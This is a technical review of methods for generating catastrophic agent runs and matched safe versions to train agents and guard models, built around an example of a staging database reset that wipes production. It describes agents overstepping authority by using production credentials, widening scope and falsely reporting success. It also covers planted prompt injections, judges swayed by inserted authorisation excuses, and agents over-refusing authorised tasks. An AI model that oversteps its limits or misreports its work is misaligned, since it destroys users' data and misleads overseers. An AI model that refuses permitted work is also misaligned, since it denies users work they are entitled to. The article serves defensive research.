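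Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, came closer to observing the result. They took tasks that teams of language-model agents had solved under repeatable settings, and reran each one with a program that intercepted one or more of the agents. The program either altered what an agent was told before it acted or replaced its answer afterwards, and the other agents responded to the altered behaviour as the run continued. Kong and colleagues kept only the 9,533 runs in which the team failed, and used them to train models that identify the responsible agent and its error.

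A developer could do the same with the staging reset in a disposable copy of the company's systems. The program would change the address just before the agent's call runs and let the server respond. The agent would then continue without further edits. It might notice that the deleted tables were the wrong ones and warn the user, or it might report success.

However, the test for keeping a run would have to change. Suppose the edited command wipes both databases, and the agent then loads the test data into staging and completes its task. A filter that keeps only failed tasks would discard this run, even though the production data is gone. It would also discard many of *AuraGen*'s bridged branches, which finish as the user expects.

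For training an agent's policy, it is usually better to end the run at the destructive call, because the training needs only that call and the steps before it. Truncated runs also work for a guard that checks each call before it executes. A guard or reward model that judges whole runs needs complete ones, preferably with endings from a live environment.

If the harmful records are truncated mid-task while the harmless ones run to the end, a model can tell them apart by looking for a final report. The harmless seed should therefore stop at the same step as the harmful record.

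### Five edits to one reset

The choice also depends on the edit, because some edits contradict later steps and others contradict earlier ones. Suppose the user has asked the agent to reset the staging database and load fresh test data, and the benign seed goes like this:

1. The agent reads the configuration file, which lists staging and production.
2. It asks the server at the staging address for its name, and the server answers "staging".
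3. It lists the tables and finds one called `load_results`, which the test data won't recreate. It asks the user, who says a colleague needs the table and to copy it somewhere safe first.
4. It copies the table.
5. It runs the project's reset script for staging, which drops all the tables.
6. It loads the test data into staging.
7. It reports that staging is ready and gives the location of the copy.

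**Swapping the target.** The program changes the script's argument at step 5 from staging to production, so the script's output now has to list production tables. Step 6 would run into the old staging tables, which are still there, and the report at step 7 would be false. Truncating at step 5 removes both of these steps, but the switch to production still looks unmotivated, because the agent has just confirmed that it is working on staging and rescued a table from it. A seed in which the agent chose the address without checking it would work better.

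**Widening the scope** changes the argument at step 5 from staging to all environments. The output becomes longer, but step 6 still works because the script has emptied staging too. The report is still true but omits the destruction of production. Nothing before step 5 needs to change. This is the cleanest of the five edits, and it represents overreach well because the agent does what the user wanted and much more.

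**Dropping a check** (step 2) does no harm by itself, because the address belongs to staging. The program also has to change the environment so that the check would have found a problem, for instance by making the staging entry in the configuration file point to the production server. Every server response from step 3 onwards is then wrong. The list should show production tables, the table the agent copied probably doesn't exist, and step 6 would load test data into the live system. Truncation at step 5 can't repair steps 3 and 4. The simplest solution is to change the address before the run starts and let the agent work from there.

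The missing check also isn't an action that training can make less likely. The committing step is still the reset at step 5, and the safe alternative is to check the server's name before resetting anything.

**Skip a confirmation.** The program deletes the question to the user and the reply at step 3. Nothing then explains step 4, so it must be deleted too. The reset command at step 5 is unchanged, but it now destroys the only copy of a colleague's results. Step 6 stays the same, and step 7 must no longer mention a copy. This edit produces a catastrophe only if the user's reply changed what the agent did. Deleting a question like "Shall I go ahead?" would not work, because the original request already answers it.

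**Removing the authorisation** changes the request to "How long would it take to reset the staging database?" and leaves the calls the same. The program has to delete the user's reply at step 3, which gives permission, together with the question it answers and the copying at step 4. The results of steps 5 and 6 can stay, because the servers behave the same way whatever the user asked. The report and any message in which the agent refers to its instructions have to change.

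TraceSafe contains a mild example of this last kind of edit. A user asks for a file called `project_summary.txt`, and the agent creates it. The edit removes the name from the request, so the same call uses a name that the user never gave. GPT-5 mini judged the edited run safe. The result isn't catastrophic, but the method has an advantage for training because the command is the same in the harmless and harmful versions, so a model can't tell them apart from the command alone.

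The five edits mostly represent honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, the two causes that red teams tend to neglect. Prompt injection takes two changes: planting the instruction in a tool result and making the agent obey it. Misaligned goals are even harder to edit in, because the agent's earlier messages show it trying to help.

### Repairing weak edits

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, point out that each record in TraceSafe contains only one altered step and doesn't mark any steps that go wrong because of it. Their own benchmark tests models that detect planted instructions, and it labels every step in 12,536 synthetic runs. A simple classifier using only surface features caught 88.0% of the runs in which the attacker took over completely, 23.1% of those in which the harmful action came after a delay, and 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful actions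 and then returned to its task. A single edit at the end of a record captures neither the delay nor the return to the task.

The remedy is to put the edit where the trouble would begin and let the consequences develop. In the staging example, the program could make production the default connection at step 2 and let the agent work normally until the reset script uses that default at step 5. The record should mark both steps.

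Adding several independent errors to one run is less useful. Kong and colleagues allow this, and they label a failed run with every error they planned, even though one error may have caused the failure by itself. A developer can check this by rerunning the task with each error alone, which takes three more runs for a record with three errors.

A bigger problem is that most edited datasets assume the edited action would cause harm. The production login might not have permission to drop tables, or the server might refuse connections from the agent's machine. The edited command would then produce an error message and do no damage. Chen and colleagues had a cybersecurity firm help check ten records for each type of risk, but even if all ten were correct, the error rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee their original runs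 were safe in every setting, since a run can succeed at its task and still do something dangerous along the way.

The developer should test both the destructive call and the seed by running each on a copy of the database and comparing the data before and after. If the unedited command also destroys something the user needed, the seed is not harmless, and editing the address won't provide a clear contrast.

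Editing the command can also make the agent's action contradict its reasoning. Before step 5, the agent may have written, "I'll reset staging now." If a program changes only the command, the agent says it will reset staging and then wipes production. A guard trained on this record could learn to look for the mismatch. An agent could learn to avoid commands that contradict its stated plan, which it seldom issues anyway. It could remain just as likely to wipe production after wrongly concluding that production is staging.

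Deleting the reasoning hides the mismatch but also removes the part of the mistake that the agent would need to unlearn. It would be better to edit the reasoning first and then let the agent write the command. Liu and colleagues produce some of their errors by replacing a sound thought with a flawed one, and Kong and colleagues can change what an agent reads before it acts. For the staging reset, the new thought might be, "`db-main-2` must be the staging copy, since the main server is `db-main-1`." The agent then writes the rest of the run itself, and the developer keeps the run if the agent resets the wrong server. Training should discourage the false conclusion as well as the command, because the command would be reasonable if the conclusion were true.

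Some edits add steps so implausible that no agent would need to unlearn them. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) used GPT-5 to insert one to three invalid steps into harmless runs, then used the edited runs to tune and test a small detector trained only on good runs. In one published example, a phone company's agent handles roaming charges, international calls, a new phone and a landline transfer. The edited version adds a search for new apps to download and a check for scheduled maintenance on phone towers. In another, the edited version has an agent looking up music close the music app between two searches and open a podcast app at the end.

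These steps are out of place but harmless, and it's hard to imagine why an agent would take them. This is partly because GPT-5 was told to write steps that were logically inconsistent with the rest of the run, whereas a real mistake usually follows from something the agent has seen or believes. Advani acknowledges that testing on anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity, and also tested the detector on two outside collections of failures.

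Replacing a step is usually safer than inserting one, because the original agent had a reason to act at that point. The developer can also require a one-sentence explanation, based only on the prefix, of why the agent would make the edited call. "The two server names look alike" would pass, but "The agent decides to check the phone towers" would not. As another check, the developer can recompute the call's probability under the agent's policy, as for calls elicited with an invented history.

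Even realistic edits can share a style. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a model for more than two passes through their data, it kept improving on their own test but got worse on failures from another source. They suspect it had begun to learn the style of the synthetic runs. Placebo edits, which alter a run in the same way but leave it harmless, can show whether a model is reacting to the editing itself.

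Automatic filters can remove some weak examples, but stricter filtering doesn't always improve the training data. Huang and colleagues trained their guard on 4,000 examples selected in different ways, and measured how often it named the right category for the risks it caught. Without filtering, it did so 55.6% of the time. Keeping only plans that scored above 2 on all five criteria lowered the figure to 54.1%, probably because the filter also removed useful examples. Filtering with a small classifier trained on people's decisions about which plans to keep raised it to 60.2%. People made those decisions while building the benchmark used to test the guard, so some of the gain may come from selecting training examples that more closely resemble the test.

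## Pairing each catastrophe with matched safe versions

A catastrophe made by editing a harmless seed run already has a safe version, which is the seed itself. A catastrophe from a red team or a weaker model doesn't come with one, and training on it alone can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a developer has 500 runs that end with a drop command on a production database and mixes them with 500 ordinary coding runs, only ten of which drop a table. A guard model that flags every drop command, without checking which database it reaches, will classify 990 of the 1,000 runs correctly. If the developer adds a matching staging reset for each catastrophe, the same rule classifies only 990 of 1,500 runs correctly, or 66%, so the guard has to learn a better rule, such as checking which database the command reaches.

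An agent can learn similar shortcuts. If it is trained only on the production resets, it could learn to avoid the database client, database work in general, or any request that contains the word "reset". Each of these would make the catastrophe less likely, so the training log would look fine, but the agent would be worse at the user's task.

A pair with a shared prefix leaves much less room for this. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred run relative to that of the rejected one. A run's log-probability is a sum over its steps, so training pushes up

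Σ log π(a⁺ₜ | h⁺ₜ) − Σ log π(a⁻ₜ | h⁻ₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the prefix before it, and the plus and minus signs mark the safe and catastrophic runs. If the runs are unrelated, every step counts, and training discourages reading the configuration file merely because the catastrophic run did so. If the runs share their first six steps, those terms cancel. Ending both runs at step 7 leaves only the choice between two calls.

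*SafeBranch* (2026) describes this kind of training for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The method rolls the agent's own unsafe runs back to the step that caused the violation, elicits a safer alternative at that step, and trains the agent on the resulting pairs.

Some policies can produce both halves of a pair. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, samples short continuations from the policy at a shared prefix and has a verifier label them. Training skips any step that doesn't yield both a safe and an unsafe continuation. A call like the production reset is so rare that this method would skip nearly every prefix, just as nearly every GRPO group would lack a catastrophe. But the agent easily produces the safe half, so only the catastrophic half needs constructing.

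However well preference pairs are matched, a low loss on a fixed set of them doesn't limit the harm a policy can do outside the training prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn dialogue, proves this by comparing two policies that behave identically on every training prompt and so have the same loss. On all other histories, one always responds safely and the other never does. Real models generalise better than that, but the result is still a reason to spread pairs over many prefixes.

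### Growing safe versions from a catastrophe

StepGen, the data generator for the guard model *StepGuard*, starts with an unsafe run and creates safe versions of it. A single language model, GLM-5.1, plans the runs, acts as the agent and simulates most of the tool results.

1. StepGen draws a risk source, a failure mode, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. The model writes a scenario and turns it into a list of tool calls, noting whether each argument comes from the user, an earlier tool result or the system. The plan must mark exactly one action as the unsafe anchor, the first unsafe decision. StepGen drops a scenario after three failed attempts at this.
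2. The model carries out the plan step by step with simulated tools, which produces the unsafe run.
3. StepGen keeps everything before the anchor and has the model write the rest twice more. In Refuse mode, the agent declines the risky action in one sentence, and the run usually ends there. In Aware mode, it points out the risk and continues the user's task safely, by removing a harmful argument or making a different call.
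4. The model writes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools. For 15 sensitive tools, including the shell, StepGen also adds an authorised call to the same tool, with arguments that come from the user.

*MobileGrail*'s harmless counterparts do a similar job for phone agents, but StepGen's separate branches allow a finer contrast between stopping and carrying on safely.

Most groups fail the checks. In a batch of 5,250 groups built around planted instructions, format rules removed 202, and a model that scored realism, authorisation and the position of the anchor removed about two thirds of the rest. That left 1,630 groups, or 31%. The full pool has 10,815 records, of which 7,907 are safe and 2,908 unsafe. *StepGuard* trained its guard on 7,000 of them, half safe and half unsafe. In the pool, 63% of records involve instructions planted in material the agent reads. Every record has a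 risk source outside the agent's own reasoning, so a developer who wanted to include the PocketOS failure would have to add it to the plans.

The team tested the effect of removing only one branch, the harmless same-tool runs. With the number of examples held constant, including these runs raised the guard's F1 score on a benchmark of harmful requests from 69.2 to 75.2. (F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) In a separate test, labels on intermediate steps raised average accuracy on whole runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. The team did not test removing the Refuse or Aware runs, so how much either contributes is unknown.

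The guard still blocked too much despite the pairing. After fine-tuning on 3,000 balanced examples, it judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Reinforcement learning that gave extra weight to the less accurate class brought these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. Of the 307 remaining false alarms, 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools and 79 were cases where the agent had dealt with a risk safely. The same-tool and Aware runs should have taught the guard about both situations.

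*AgentDoG2* adapted the scheme for two guards. For AgentDoG-Step, which checks each call before it runs, the paper kept the four kinds of run but split them into individual decisions, each with only the history up to that point. It also labelled safe steps with any visible risk. For example, if an agent ignores a planted comment about the database address, its next step is safe but still carries the label for prompt injection. In a controlled comparison, labelling risks on safe steps raised F1 for safe actions from 94.7% to 96.2% after fine-tuning, but the gap was only half a point after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

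The larger change was for the guard that judges complete runs. For this guard, the team started with a real, harmless workflow and introduced a risk partway through, such as a misleading tool result. A model then wrote one unsafe continuation and up to three safe ones, in which the agent refuses or asks for help, handles the risk and finishes the authorised work, or ignores the risk and carries on as normal. The safe continuations all share the unsafe run's prefix, unlike StepGen's harmless run, which has its own. But a group needs only one valid safe continuation to be kept, so some groups may lack the most useful contrast.

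AgentDoG-Step did better than StepGuard on benchmarks of single actions. Its 4-billion-parameter version averaged 94.0% correct on whichever class it handled worse, safe or unsafe, while StepGuard averaged 81.8% on its own worse class. The two guards also differed in base model, labels and training data, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the grouping.

The same team also trained agents, using only the safe half of each pair. It took recorded failures, kept each one up to the unsafe decision, had a model write a safer continuation, and fine-tuned the agent to imitate that continuation. This avoids any risk of teaching the catastrophe, but it doesn't test whether showing the agent the catastrophic half would help.

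### Keeping the action and changing the authority

StepGen changes what the agent does in a fixed situation, whereas *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task almost the same and changes whether the agent has permission. Its benchmark has 1,000 families of four tasks each. To build a family, a language model starts with an openly harmful task and disguises it as routine work. It then writes the closest harmless task and a version of that harmless task in alarming language. In one family, all four tasks add a $50,000 invoice to a budget log.

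| Type of task | What the user asks for | Should the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | A false invoice in the company's financial system, to mislead auditors | No |
| Harmful but routine-sounding | An "adjusted" invoice in the same system, to prepare for an audit | No |
| Plainly harmless | A mock invoice in an isolated test environment | Yes |
| Harmless but alarming | A "fabricated" invoice, "injected" into a log in the test environment | Yes |

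An agent that reacts to suspicious words will get the two disguised tasks wrong. Many agents refuse too readily, as these results for five of the 17 systems tested show.

| System | Completed alarming but authorised tasks | Acted safely on routine-sounding harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
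| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a family was to handle the harmful task safely but fail the authorised one. The figures probably overstate how often agents would refuse real work, because the wording can be very odd. One task asks the agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system to praise a student. But engineers do talk about nuking or killing databases, so a few pairs for the staging reset should use such language.

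Yang and colleagues also trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites an agent's reasoning just before the agent chooses its next action. Its training examples have three labels, which the staging reset illustrates here.

| Label | The agent's reasoning | What the model learns to return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "The staging login works, so I'll reset staging." | The same reasoning |
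| Unsafe | "The staging login failed, so I'll use the production one." | "The staging login failed, so I'll tell the user." |
| Over-refusing | "Dropping tables is destructive, so I have to stop." | "The user asked me to reset staging, so I'll go ahead." |

Corrections change as little as possible. A correction to an over-refusal has to resume the work, and general safety advice does not qualify.

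Across ten systems, the rewriter raised completion of the alarming but authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safe behaviour on the routine-sounding harmful tasks by an average of 5.4 points. With the rewriter, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the alarming but authorised tasks, up from 28.7%, without becoming less safe on the routine-sounding harmful ones. But its safety across all four types of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

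Some of the improvement came from the extra rewriting step rather than the training. An untrained rewriter raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7% but lowered its safety on the disguised harmful tasks to 87.6%. With an earlier 7-billion-parameter rewriter, built to make agents safer, safety stayed at 99.7% but the agent completed only 32.6% of the authorised tasks. That fits the idea that a model needs explicit examples of over-refusal, although the two trained rewriters also differed in size. All of these results come from attaching a rewriter to the agent, without changing the agent's own policy.

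Yang and colleagues' rules for this training data allow the "unsafe" label only in tasks where the request is harmful. A developer making catastrophic negatives would have to drop that restriction, because it rules out labeling an agent "unsafe" when it wipes production while carrying out an honest request to reset staging.

### Rewriting a harmful run into a harmless one

A developer who has reconstructed a real incident starts with the catastrophe and needs to derive a harmless version from it, the reverse of editing a benign seed. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this with conversations in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*. They used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples to train RECAST, a model that predicts whether a conversation will turn harmful within the next few turns.

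One language model picks out the earlier turns that the harmful ending depends on. Another rewrites those turns and the ending to serve a safe purpose, keeping the topic, the terminology and the number of turns. An evaluator then checks that the result is harmless. The researchers also balanced the lengths of the two classes so that a conversation would not look dangerous merely because it was long.

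In one pair, both conversations spend four turns on car theft trends and anti-theft technology. In the fifth turn, the harmful conversation moves to the gaps between defences, while the harmless one moves to how to overcome the problems that anti-theft systems face. RECAST put the chance of harm within three turns at 85% for the harmful conversation and 0.5% for the harmless one, so the topic alone did not trigger a warning.

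However, the assistant in the harmless conversation refuses several requests that the assistant in the harmful one answers, even though the rewriting instructions rule out generic refusals. A model could learn from this pair that a refusal means the conversation is safe. Lin and colleagues tested RECAST with various parts removed, but they did not remove the rewritten conversations, so the effect of those conversations on its 12.3% false alarm rate is unknown.

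For the PocketOS incident, the rewrite could begin where the agent starts looking for another access token. In the safe version, the agent would report the credential mismatch instead. If the rewrite changes several steps before the destructive call, the two runs no longer share a prefix up to that call. Such a pair is better suited to training a guard or reward model that judges whole runs than to training an agent on one decision.

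### A four-way group for the database reset

StepGen's branches and a change of authority can go into the same group. In the staging reset example, the password has expired, the same file contains the production credentials, and the user has written, "Reset the staging database and load fresh test data."

| Version | What the agent does next | What a model might learn if this version were missing |
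|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Runs the reset script with the production credentials | Any credential in the file will do |
| Refusing | Reports the expired password and stops | There is always some way to carry on |
| Risk-aware | Asks for a new staging password and prepares the test data in the meantime | A failed login ends the job |
| Authorised | Runs the reset script with the production credentials | Production is off limits, whatever the user wants |

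In the authorised version, the request is "Reset both databases. We haven't launched yet, so production only holds trial data." The rest of the prefix and the next command are the same as in the catastrophic version, so a model that looks only at the command can't get both right.

The group gives two useful DPO pairs. With the original request, the risk-aware action is preferred over the production reset. With the changed request, the production reset is preferred over a needless refusal. Because the same command is rejected in one pair and preferred in the other, the agent has to use the request to tell the cases apart.

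As with edited runs, all four records should stop at the same step, which here is the agent's next action, and the commands should share a style. Otherwise length or wording could reveal which records are safe.

### What the safe version should do

The right safe version depends on what the agent knows when it acts. If the staging credentials work, the agent should reset staging. Stopping to ask would be over-refusal by Yang and colleagues' definition, because a safe action could still complete the task. If the staging password has expired, the agent can't finish without help, so it should ask. Refusing outright makes sense when no part of the request is legitimate. If only a planted comment is harmful, the agent should ignore the comment and do the user's task.

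Too many refusals can burden users. Suppose an agent sees both sets of credentials 1,000 times and would have used the wrong set once. If training makes it stop in a tenth of these cases, users are interrupted about 100 times to prevent at most one production reset. Some companies would accept that to protect their customer records, but few would accept it for every file an agent might delete.

Results from guards also suggest that it is better to give the agent an alternative than only to block it. With GPT-5.5, GuardAgent, which writes code to block unsafe calls, reduced completion of the alarming but authorised tasks from 28.7% to 18.2%, while the trained rewriter doubled it. Blocking doesn't always reduce the completion of legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, *StepGuard* cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% and left completion of user tasks about the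 same. On AgentHarm, which has openly malicious requests and harmless counterparts, it reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

When the catastrophe comes from the agent doing too much, the best safe version is often the same action with a narrower scope. If the user asked to reset staging and the catastrophic call resets all environments, the safe call can reset only staging. This gives the user everything they asked for, and the two calls differ in a single argument.

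Taking a backup first is easier to misuse. It suits a destructive action that the user has authorised but that has uncertain consequences, such as resetting a staging database that contains a colleague's results. It doesn't make an unauthorised production reset safe, because customers still lose service until someone restores the data, and the copy may put private records where they don't belong. If backups appear only in safe runs, an agent could learn that making one entitles it to delete anything. A few catastrophic runs should therefore show the agent carefully backing up production and then wiping it.

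## Simulating the damage and confirming the label

An agent learns the right lesson from a matched pair only if the catastrophic call would have destroyed something and the safe call would not. A developer can check this by running each call in a disposable copy of the company's systems or by having a language model simulate the result. The option that takes the fewest resources is to stop before the call runs, as TraceSafe does with its edited calls, and judge the likely effect from the text.

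| | Run the call | Simulate the result | Stop before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Building the environment and restoring it after each run | One or more model calls per tool result | Almost nothing |
| Fidelity | High for everything the copy includes | Uneven, and errors can look plausible | The effect is a guess |
| What the record gains | The real reply, the changed data and any later steps | An invented reply and sometimes an invented state | Nothing beyond the call |

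### Running the call

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 716 coding tasks that agents actually carry out. Each run starts in a fresh Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, code and, where the task needs one, a database. The test program records every command, its output and the changes to the workspace. One example that motivated the benchmark is a database reset, which is routine in development but catastrophic in production.

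Environments like these could supply failures as well as confirm them, although *SABER* trained neither agents nor guards. In the 186 tasks with no attacker, the 13 models broke a safety rule in 68.3% of the runs that counted. Many of these violations would be too mild to use as catastrophic negatives, since just recommending an unsafe action can be a violation.

Hu and colleagues note that containers also leave out cloud permission systems, permissions that differ between users, and long-running services. PocketOS lost its data through a token with too much access and a hosting company's API, so anyone recreating that incident would also have to build a stand-in for the API.

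The usual objection to running destructive calls is the work of cleaning up afterwards. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, argue that restoring a real machine from a snapshot after every unsafe action is too slow for collecting more than 10,000 examples, and that running malware could endanger the host. When testing their system, they left out a set of phishing tests that used a live Gmail account because they could not reliably restore emails that an agent had deleted in earlier runs.

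The time needed to restore the environment after each run depends on what the agent can damage. If restoring a desktop takes two minutes, restoring it after 10,000 runs takes 333 machine-hours. A small database of made-up customers might take five seconds per run, or 14 hours in total, and several copies can run at once. It is therefore practical to run the staging reset for real. Simulation makes more sense for graphical desktops and for outside services that the developer can't copy.

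### A simulator that keeps a record of the world

*MirrorGuard* replaces the desktop with a structured record of the open windows, the buttons and text fields in each one, and a tree of files with their contents. When the agent acts, a language model rewrites the record to reflect the result. Ordinary program code then describes the active window to the agent in words, so the description can't include a button that isn't in the record. A deleted file should stay deleted, provided the model updates the record correctly.

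Zhang and colleagues used the simulator to produce runs for 1,288 risky tasks. A model judged each of the agent's thoughts and rewrote the unsafe ones. This gave 24,383 examples, 61% of which needed correction. The team did not train the agents on these examples, but used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that corrects an agent's reasoning before the agent acts, much like the rewriter in *AGENTBOUNDARY*.

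The corrector learned from text alone, but it worked on screenshots of real applications. On RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risks in computer use, it reduced the unsafe rate of the UI-TARS agent from 66.5% to 13.0%. Across six agents, unsafe rates fell from 47–67% to 6–19%. The corrector wrongly stopped two of the 39 harmless tasks tested, or about 5%.

To test whether the record of the world mattered, the team trained another corrector on runs that a language model had written straight from task descriptions. Averaged over three kinds of risk, two agents behaved unsafely in 83% and 76% of cases with this corrector, compared with 16% and 20% with the original. When the task was to push files to GitHub, the agents leaked data every time with this corrector and 41% of the time with the original. To avoid the leak, they had to check what was in the folder, and runs written without stored folder contents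 give a model little practice at that.

However, the simulator is biased towards damage. Its instructions require every click to change something, and when the result is unclear, the model must choose the outcome that best fits the user's goal. A simulated drop command would therefore tend to succeed where a real server might reject it. This matters little in *MirrorGuard*, which labels the agent's reasoning rather than the damage, but it would matter much more to a developer who needs to know whether the production tables were deleted.

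*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict such changes. It gave seven models the exact state before a tool call and the tool's code, then compared each prediction with what happened when the code ran. The models almost always predicted the resulting state correctly when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong timestamp counted as a failure, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. But the errors often didn't show in the reply to the agent. For four of the models, when a call should have changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. So a simulator could return a message saying twelve tables had been dropped while its record still contained them.

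*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for tests in which a language model simulates the tools. It also finds that benchmarks with more realistic environments report more unsafe behaviour, so simulated tests can miss real failures as well as report false ones.

### Simulation by committee

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, divide the work among several models and keep no separate record of the world.

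1. A manager breaks a strategy for producing a risk into jobs. An instructor writes the user's request, another model defines the tools, and a grader writes down what would count as safe and unsafe. If the risk is a planted instruction, a further model decides where to put it.
2. An executor, here an uncensored Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, works on the task. A simulator makes up each tool result from the tool's description, the call and the run so far.
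3. A reviewer checks that the run fits the task, shows the intended risk and is complete. If it fails, the pipeline tries again, up to a fixed limit, and the manager can send faulty parts back to the model that wrote them.
4. GPT-5.5 picks out the key decisions, labels the prefix of each one as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarises what happens afterwards.

The result was 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many runs the reviewer rejected or how often people agreed with GPT-5.5's labels. The simulator can let any call succeed, and the review keeps runs that show the intended risk, so the review may add to the bias towards damage.

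The data were still good enough to train a guard. On LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long tasks, the guard cut the rate of unsafe outcomes from 84.2% to 7.5%. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 16.6% to 5.4% without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. The risks also include wrong assumptions and actions beyond what the user asked for.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method. One model wrote each entire run, including the tool results, and a filter removed inconsistent calls and unsupported labels. The guard trained on these runs had the best average score of 20 systems on six benchmarks. Its F1 score was 99.4 on ATBench, where the runs are synthetic, but 62.8 on OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in containers. Every other system also scored lower on OpenAgentSafety, so the method of generating data can't explain the whole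 gap.

A guard can apparently learn a lot from damage that never happened. Nobody in these projects trained an agent's policy on the simulated catastrophes.

### How labels go wrong

Some calls that look destructive do nothing. The login may lack permission, or the agent may never commit the database transaction containing the command. `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS customers` reports success even on a server with no such table.

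A failed attempt may still be a valid negative example, because the agent couldn't have known that the call would fail. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent executed, not actions that were proposed or blocked. That rule is sensible for counting catastrophes, but training data needs a third label, such as "attempted", to keep failed calls without overstating their severity.

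Other calls look harmless but cause damage because of something that happened earlier. In an example from *JANUS*, a user's graphics software depends on a particular version of a driver. The agent later installs a newer driver to train a model, and the graphics software stops working. In the staging example, an engineer might have linked a staging table to the production table, so that deleting rows from one also deletes them from the other. The reset script would then erase customer records even if it connected to the right server with the right credentials. Feng and colleagues label complete runs partly because whether an action is safe can depend on earlier steps.

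A model judge may miss the link for the same reason the generator did. If neither accounts for linked tables, the simulator reports a clean reset and the judge approves it. *MirrorGuard* uses the same DeepSeek model as simulator and judge. *AgentDoG* labels its ATBench benchmark by a majority vote of four models and marks runs as hard when they disagree, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

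A label can also place the error at the wrong step. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guard that screens actions before they run, looks for the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard, not one that merely looks unsafe. When a source has no reliable step labels, GPT-5.1 suggests the step and two people review it independently. If the run doesn't contain enough evidence to locate the step, the example keeps only its overall label. A developer training a policy should discard such examples or run them again with better logging.

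### Comparing programs, models and people

In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on phone agents, a program first checks the phone's final state, and a model judges only the runs that the program can't settle. Published rates of agreement between people and model judges may be less reassuring than they first appear.

| Source | What people checked | Agreement with the model judge |
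|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 thoughts from simulated runs | 99.3% |
| *MobileWorldSafety* | 76 runs that the program couldn't settle | 92.1% |
| Setia and colleagues, using OS-Harm's judge | 150 runs by computer-use agents | 84% |

*MirrorGuard* has the highest agreement with people, but its judge also has the easiest task because it receives a description of the risk and the expected safe behaviour. When harm is rare, a judge can agree with people on most runs and still miss much of the harm. In the 50 OS-Harm runs that tested for misbehaviour without an attacker or a malicious user, the judge agreed with people 94% of the time but missed three of the eight violations. If people read the same simulated transcript as the judge, their agreement with it can't show that a real server would have lost any data.

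The OS-Harm figures come from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), which compares two ways of using a model as a judge. One judge read the transcript, while the other inspected the environment afterwards with read-only tools and without seeing the transcript. Of 127 real harms, both judges caught 66, only the inspecting judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18.

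In one run, the inspecting judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, because it had no snapshot from before the run. In another, it looked before the damage had appeared. The transcript judge caught the harm in four of six runs, but in only one of six when Setia and colleagues added text claiming that the action was authorised and kept the commands and results identical. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but generators often write such excuses into their negatives.

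The OS-Harm results suggest that keeping a negative for training only when both judges call it harmful barely improves on using the transcript judge alone. On 86 runs that people had labelled harmless, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms and the inspecting judge raised 14, but together they flagged only 15 different runs, so both flagged the same five. The judges shared a model and a list of harms, which may explain the overlap. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, because people had labelled the runs from transcripts.

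Giving one judge both kinds of evidence isn't a good substitute for using two separate judges. With the transcript, the single judge made about half as many tool calls (12.6 per run, compared with 24.1), and it caught slightly fewer harms than the two judges combined.

A program that compares exact states avoids the shared blind spots if it checks the right parts of the state. *MobileGrail*'s verifier relies on exact records of each action's effect. Hu and colleagues also use rules, some to detect changes in the workspace and others to detect dangerous commands. Their model judge can add a violation but never remove one, which suits a benchmark meant to miss as few violations as possible. In training data, however, a rule that matches the text of a drop command could mislabel a command that failed, so a state comparison should be able to overrule the rule.

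Human reviewers are most useful for checking cases where the program and the judge disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. If they check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. They should have access to the environment as well as the transcript.

### Checking the staging reset

For the staging reset, the program should save the state just before the destructive call and compare it with the state afterwards. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a table's contents, reveals changes that leave the number of rows the same.

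| What to compare | What confirms a catastrophe | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the server that received the call | It is production | A "staging" address that points to production |
| Production tables, row counts and checksums | Tables or rows have gone | A command that reported success but did nothing |
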